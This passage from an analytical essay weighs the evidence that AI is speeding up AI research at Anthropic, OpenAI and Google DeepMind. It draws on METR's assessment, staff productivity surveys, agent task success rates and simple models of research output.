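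METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. If so, software progress must have sped up by more than the index did. Suppose compute and software each supplied half of the earlier growth, which is near the middle of the published splits. If the earlier growth rate is set to 1 and the new rate is 1.9, compute still contributes 0.5, so software's contribution must have risen from 0.5 to 1.4, almost threefold. Software would then supply about three quarters of Anthropic's progress. This calculation assumes that the index rises in proportion to the logarithm of effective compute, which is only roughly true. It is still some of the best recent evidence for the first premise, that software supplies a large share of progress.

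METR also looked for bottlenecks and found no sign that algorithms, training compute, experiment compute or data would block further progress in the next 12 months. But its view had changed several times as new information arrived, and it said it was not confident in its current one. Anthropic redacted the analysis behind that view.

### Objections to the assessment

The redactions are the most obvious problem. METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR kept the right to publish its conclusions and to disclose which depended on redacted material. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam calls it irresponsible for a company that expects AI to double its pace of progress to withhold this evidence.

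Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He argued, in a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), that publishing the causes of the speed-up would show other developers how to go faster. That risk is real, but the redactions leave outsiders relying on METR's judgement. Full publication might not have settled the matter either. According to METR's summary, reprinted in German in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organizations were unsure how to combine it.

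There are some reasons to trust METR's judgement. It takes no payment for its evaluations, although AI companies give it access and free use of their models. In May, it criticized the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report because the evidence didn't adequately support the conclusion. Its staff had no stake in finding a large effect. Mowshowitz reports that the team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

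A second criticism is that benchmarks favour work that a computer can check, and METR lists this among the reasons it might have overestimated the acceleration. Models can improve quickly at such work. Anthropic asks each new model to make the code that trains a small AI model run as fast as possible. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a 3-fold speed-up in May 2025, and Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4-fold.

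Agents do much worse on tasks whose results can't be checked automatically. In *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, a team at Princeton and its collaborators gave frontier agents the research questions from two unpublished AI papers, thousands of dollars of computing and six days to work. The researchers who wrote the original papers reviewed the agents' papers and rejected both. The agents had dropped promising ideas after testing them on poor data, and they stopped with more than half of their budget for running models unspent. Two projects are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that AI had written the papers. But the agents failed because of poor judgement, which an index of checkable tasks would largely miss.

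Models' research judgement may be improving too. Anthropic took 129 moments when one of its researchers had gone off course, showed Claude the work up to that point and asked for the next step. A second Claude, which could see how the session ended, preferred the suggestion from Anthropic's best model of November 2025 to the researcher's choice 51 per cent of the time. For the best model of April 2026, the figure was 64 per cent. Anthropic points out that it picked moments when the researcher's choice could have been better, so the rise between models is more informative than the percentages themselves, which don't compare models with researchers in general.

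The old pace may also have been unusually slow. Naam argues that much of Anthropic's acceleration came from catching up with its rivals, which is easier than advancing the frontier. METR lists a low growth rate in 2023–2025 as another reason it might have overestimated the change. For example, if a normal pace on Anthropic's index were 20 points a year instead of 15.5, growth of 28.8 points would be an acceleration of 1.4 times, not 1.86.

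Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds that progress sped up on three of four public measures, apparently because of reasoning models. METR's baseline period includes models with and without reasoning, so part of the later growth may come from the switch to reasoning, whether people or AI did the research. METR partly agrees, since it thinks causes other than AI probably played a large role in late 2025. If AI's share has grown since then while the overall pace stayed at about 1.9, some of those other causes must have weakened.

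The remaining alternative explanation for the acceleration is spending. Naam reports that the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano attribute much of it to faster growth in spending and other inputs, and that their analysis doesn't settle how much AI itself contributed. This doesn't contradict METR's finding about training compute, because companies also spend on experiments, data, staff and the chips that run AI agents. The public version of the assessment doesn't show how quickly each of these grew.

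### From merged code to faster research

Anthropic reported in June that a typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. It said the true gain in productivity was almost certainly smaller. More code doesn't mean proportionally more research, because researchers also think, plan experiments and interpret results.

Kwa (2026), in a note for METR, tried to work out what the eightfold rise implies. He assumed that before AI, coding took about half of a researcher's time, and that research output depends on code and other work as follows:

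Y = (code)^0.5 × (other work)^0.5

If AI helps only with code, eight times the code multiplies output by the square root of 8, or 2.83.

That equation assumes an elasticity of substitution of 1 between coding and other work, but Kwa found that other values hardly change the answer. If the two are poor substitutes, with an elasticity of 0.5, researchers would respond to faster coding by spending less time on it. To produce eight times the code, they would need AI to make each hour of coding 23 times as productive. That would free many hours for other work, and output would rise 2.75-fold. If the two are good substitutes, with an elasticity of 2, researchers would spend more time coding. Each hour would have to be only 4.8 times as productive, and output would rise 2.91-fold.

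The quality of the code matters more. AI may use more lines for the same job, or researchers may ask it for tools they would never have bothered to write. Based on an earlier METR experiment with a very wide margin of error, Kwa estimates that AI-written code could be 1.83 times as long as human code. The eightfold rise would then be equivalent to a 4.4-fold rise. If AI also helps less with the most important code, researchers' output would rise only 1.8- to 2.1-fold. His overall estimate is about 2.5-fold. The note presents his own opinion, and some of his colleagues at METR disagree.

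Staff surveys give higher figures. In March, Anthropic's researchers reported a fourfold gain, the median of 130 answers, though Anthropic expects the true gain was somewhat lower. By October, users of its best internal model were reporting a gain of about 12-fold in informal polls, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR treated those polls as very weak evidence, because people answered them with little effort and one person's gain doesn't translate directly to the company. Developers can also misjudge the direction of the effect. In METR's 2025 experiment, open-source developers thought AI had made them about 20 per cent faster when it had made them about 20 per cent slower.

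Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* uses a more demanding definition of a fourfold acceleration of labour. AI meets it if Anthropic would gain just as much from staff who had no AI but did four hours' work in every hour, in meetings and thinking as well as coding. The post finds it very unlikely that Anthropic's models at the time met this standard. An engineer who finishes a routine task four times as fast could truthfully report a fourfold gain while falling far short of it.

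Research also depends on compute, so Kwa estimates how much the gain in labour productivity speeds up research using a rule from Greenblatt, in which research speed is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. With compute unchanged, labour that is 2.83 times as productive makes research 1.77 times as fast, and doubling research speed requires a 3.5-fold gain in labour productivity. If labour's exponent is a third, as OpenAI's spending suggests, the 2.83-fold gain makes research 1.4 times as fast.

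| Measure at Anthropic | Factor | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Code merged per engineer | 8 | Second quarter of 2026 against 2024 |
| Output that staff report for themselves | 4 | March 2026, against no AI |
| The same, with the best internal model | About 12 | October 2026, against no AI |
| Researcher output, Kwa's estimate | About 2.5 | Second quarter of 2026, against no AI |
| Research speed, from Kwa's estimate and Greenblatt's rule | 1.7 | Second quarter of 2026, against no AI |
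| Growth of the capability index | 1.9 | Since October 2025, against the earlier pace |
| Part of progress due to AI, from METR's 80 per cent | 1.7 | October 2026, against no AI |

The two figures of 1.7 agree more closely than their inputs justify, since one comes from counting lines of code, the other comes from benchmark scores, and they describe different months. If the 12-fold reports were accurate, Greenblatt's rule would imply that research is almost four times as fast, which is outside METR's range for the overall acceleration. Either the staff overestimate their gain or extra labour speeds up research less than the rule assumes.

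In April, Anthropic said that AI's effect was well short of doubling its overall pace of progress. Its August risk report still estimated less than a doubling, but with less confidence, Benzinga (2026) reported. METR later compared the public and private versions of the August report and judged that the public one understated the acceleration, according to *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

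### OpenAI's records

OpenAI has published less about its overall pace but more about its agents' work. Its *Research acceleration* report of 18 November estimates that agents completed 46 per cent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13 to 35 per cent. OpenAI warned that part of the rise may come from researchers changing which tasks they give to agents (Infobae, *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la*, 2026).

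Success also depended on the kind of work. Agents succeeded 79 per cent of the time at monitoring training runs, 35 per cent at launching them and 25 per cent at writing the code that serves models to users. If all of these steps are necessary, the slow ones limit the speed of the whole process, much as human-only tasks do in Tadepalli's model.

People still supplied most of the main ideas. OpenAI's researchers credited people with every main idea they named for GPT-6 Astra, released in September. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, some pre-training researchers developed ideas in conversation with OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. One credited Codex with key insights, and another said his idea worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers in post-training and safety monitoring credited people with all of their ideas.

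The November report also contains rare evidence on the trade-off between labour and compute. OpenAI asked 101 research staff what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months, according to the Russian-language article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). The median answer was 40 per cent of their team's headcount and, in a separate question, 30 per cent of its compute.

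These answers imply a fairly modest overall gain. Suppose a team's output is proportional to L^a × K^(1−a), where L is labour and K is compute, and agents multiply each person's labour by m. If 60 per cent of the staff with agents can do as much as the full staff without them, 0.6 × m = 1, so m is 1.67. The answer about compute requires

1.67^a × 0.7^(1−a) = 1

which gives a weight on labour of about 0.41. Agents then raise the team's output by a factor of 1.67^0.41, or 1.23. This is far below the gains that Anthropic's staff reported for themselves, though the companies asked very different questions. People may dislike the thought of losing colleagues, and the medians of two separate questions need not describe any real person's view.

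The answers are only weak evidence about the fourth premise, that research labour can substitute for compute. They suggest that losing 30 per cent of its compute would hurt a team about as much as losing 40 per cent of its people. They don't show what would happen if labour grew a thousandfold, because the calculation assumes an elasticity of 1 instead of measuring it.

OpenAI's agents also use a rapidly growing amount of compute. The median researcher's daily use in October was worth $2,400 at OpenAI's customer prices, up from a little over $600 in mid-August. At the October rate, that is $600,000 per researcher over 250 working days. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August, and that OpenAI linked the rise to both Codex and a larger supply of compute. With a fixed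 stock of chips, the number of agents could grow this quickly only if each agent needed less compute or if agents took chips from other work.

Like Anthropic, OpenAI has seen code per contributor rise severalfold and warns that lines of code aren't the same as progress, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says Its Team Relies on AI Coding Agents*. Its capability growth has changed much less. On OpenAI's internal version of the Epoch index, its best models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025, compared with the 14 points a year that Epoch AI measures for the industry since late 2024. If the two scales are comparable, that is only about 17 per cent faster. In its first report, in September, OpenAI said that overall progress would probably not keep up with its measures of research activity.

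### Google DeepMind and public discoveries

Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that AI had not significantly sped up its progress, according to an article in Decrypt that month. AI wrote most of its production code, but the company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88 per cent of code changes. Gemini 4 Argon scored above that trend, which the company credited to more compute and organizational investment. Naam calculates from the company's data that its agents reached an 80 per cent success rate only on tasks that take a person about nine minutes.

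Koray Kavukcuoglu, who leads the company's AI development, gave a different impression in an interview that The News International reported on 29 November. He called recursive self-improvement, in the broad sense, a major factor in the company's recent gains. Both statements can be true. If ideas are getting harder to find, a company needs more research effort each year to keep a steady pace, and AI may be supplying much of the increase. AI could therefore be contributing even though the index is steady, but the index does show that a company can have large amounts of AI-written code without any change in its rate of progress.

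The difference between the three companies makes it harder to treat Anthropic's doubling as the normal effect of using AI in research. Anthropic may use AI better, its earlier pace may have been slower, or its index may favour the tasks at which its models improve fastest. Comparing all three companies on the same benchmarks, including their unreleased models, would help separate these explanations.

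Public discoveries provide a check that doesn't depend on what companies choose to disclose. In August, Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush published a study in METR's *Notes* that uses public records in cyber security, mathematics and algorithms to test whether the rate of discovery has risen since language models arrived. These records measure results rather than activity. But discoveries could also increase because more people are looking for them, and faster discovery in mathematics or cyber security doesn't necessarily mean that the models themselves are improving faster.

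### A doubled rate and a self-sustaining one

Anthropic's outside inputs, such as compute, grew throughout the period METR studied, so a doubled pace of progress doesn't show that the progress has become self-sustaining.

Suppose, for example, that software becomes four times as efficient over a year and r is 1, so research effort has to grow fourfold to keep the pace of progress steady. Hiring and new chips triple the effort, and AI multiplies it by a further 2.67. Total effort rises 8-fold, twice what a steady pace requires, so the pace doubles. If hiring and chip purchases had stopped and software had still reached the same level, effort would have risen only 2.67-fold. The pace would have fallen to two thirds of its starting value, even though AI made the same contribution.

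A self-sustaining process should keep raising the pace of progress, while a one-time improvement, such as the adoption of coding agents, would raise it once. Anthropic's figure of 1.86 in April is close to METR's 1.9 in November, so the acceleration looks more like a single step. But the margins of error are too wide to rule out a continuing rise, and METR mentions signs that some growth rates had recently increased again. Another year of data on the same index would be much more informative than a more precise estimate of the first jump.

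The evidence is mixed on the second premise, that software progress is not just a by-product of growing compute. Gains that depend on scale would contribute steadily as long as compute grew steadily, so they can't easily explain a sudden change of pace. But Anthropic kept enlarging its training runs, and its researchers may have needed that growth to benefit from their new ideas.

Anthropic's private data would help most with the third premise, that returns to research don't fall too fast. METR saw records of algorithmic efficiency, headcount and compute over time, which are the quantities needed to estimate r for a single company. It reported no strongly diminishing returns, but the public version doesn't include the figures others would need to calculate r. The finding also covers only progress so far and the following 12 months, with growing compute.
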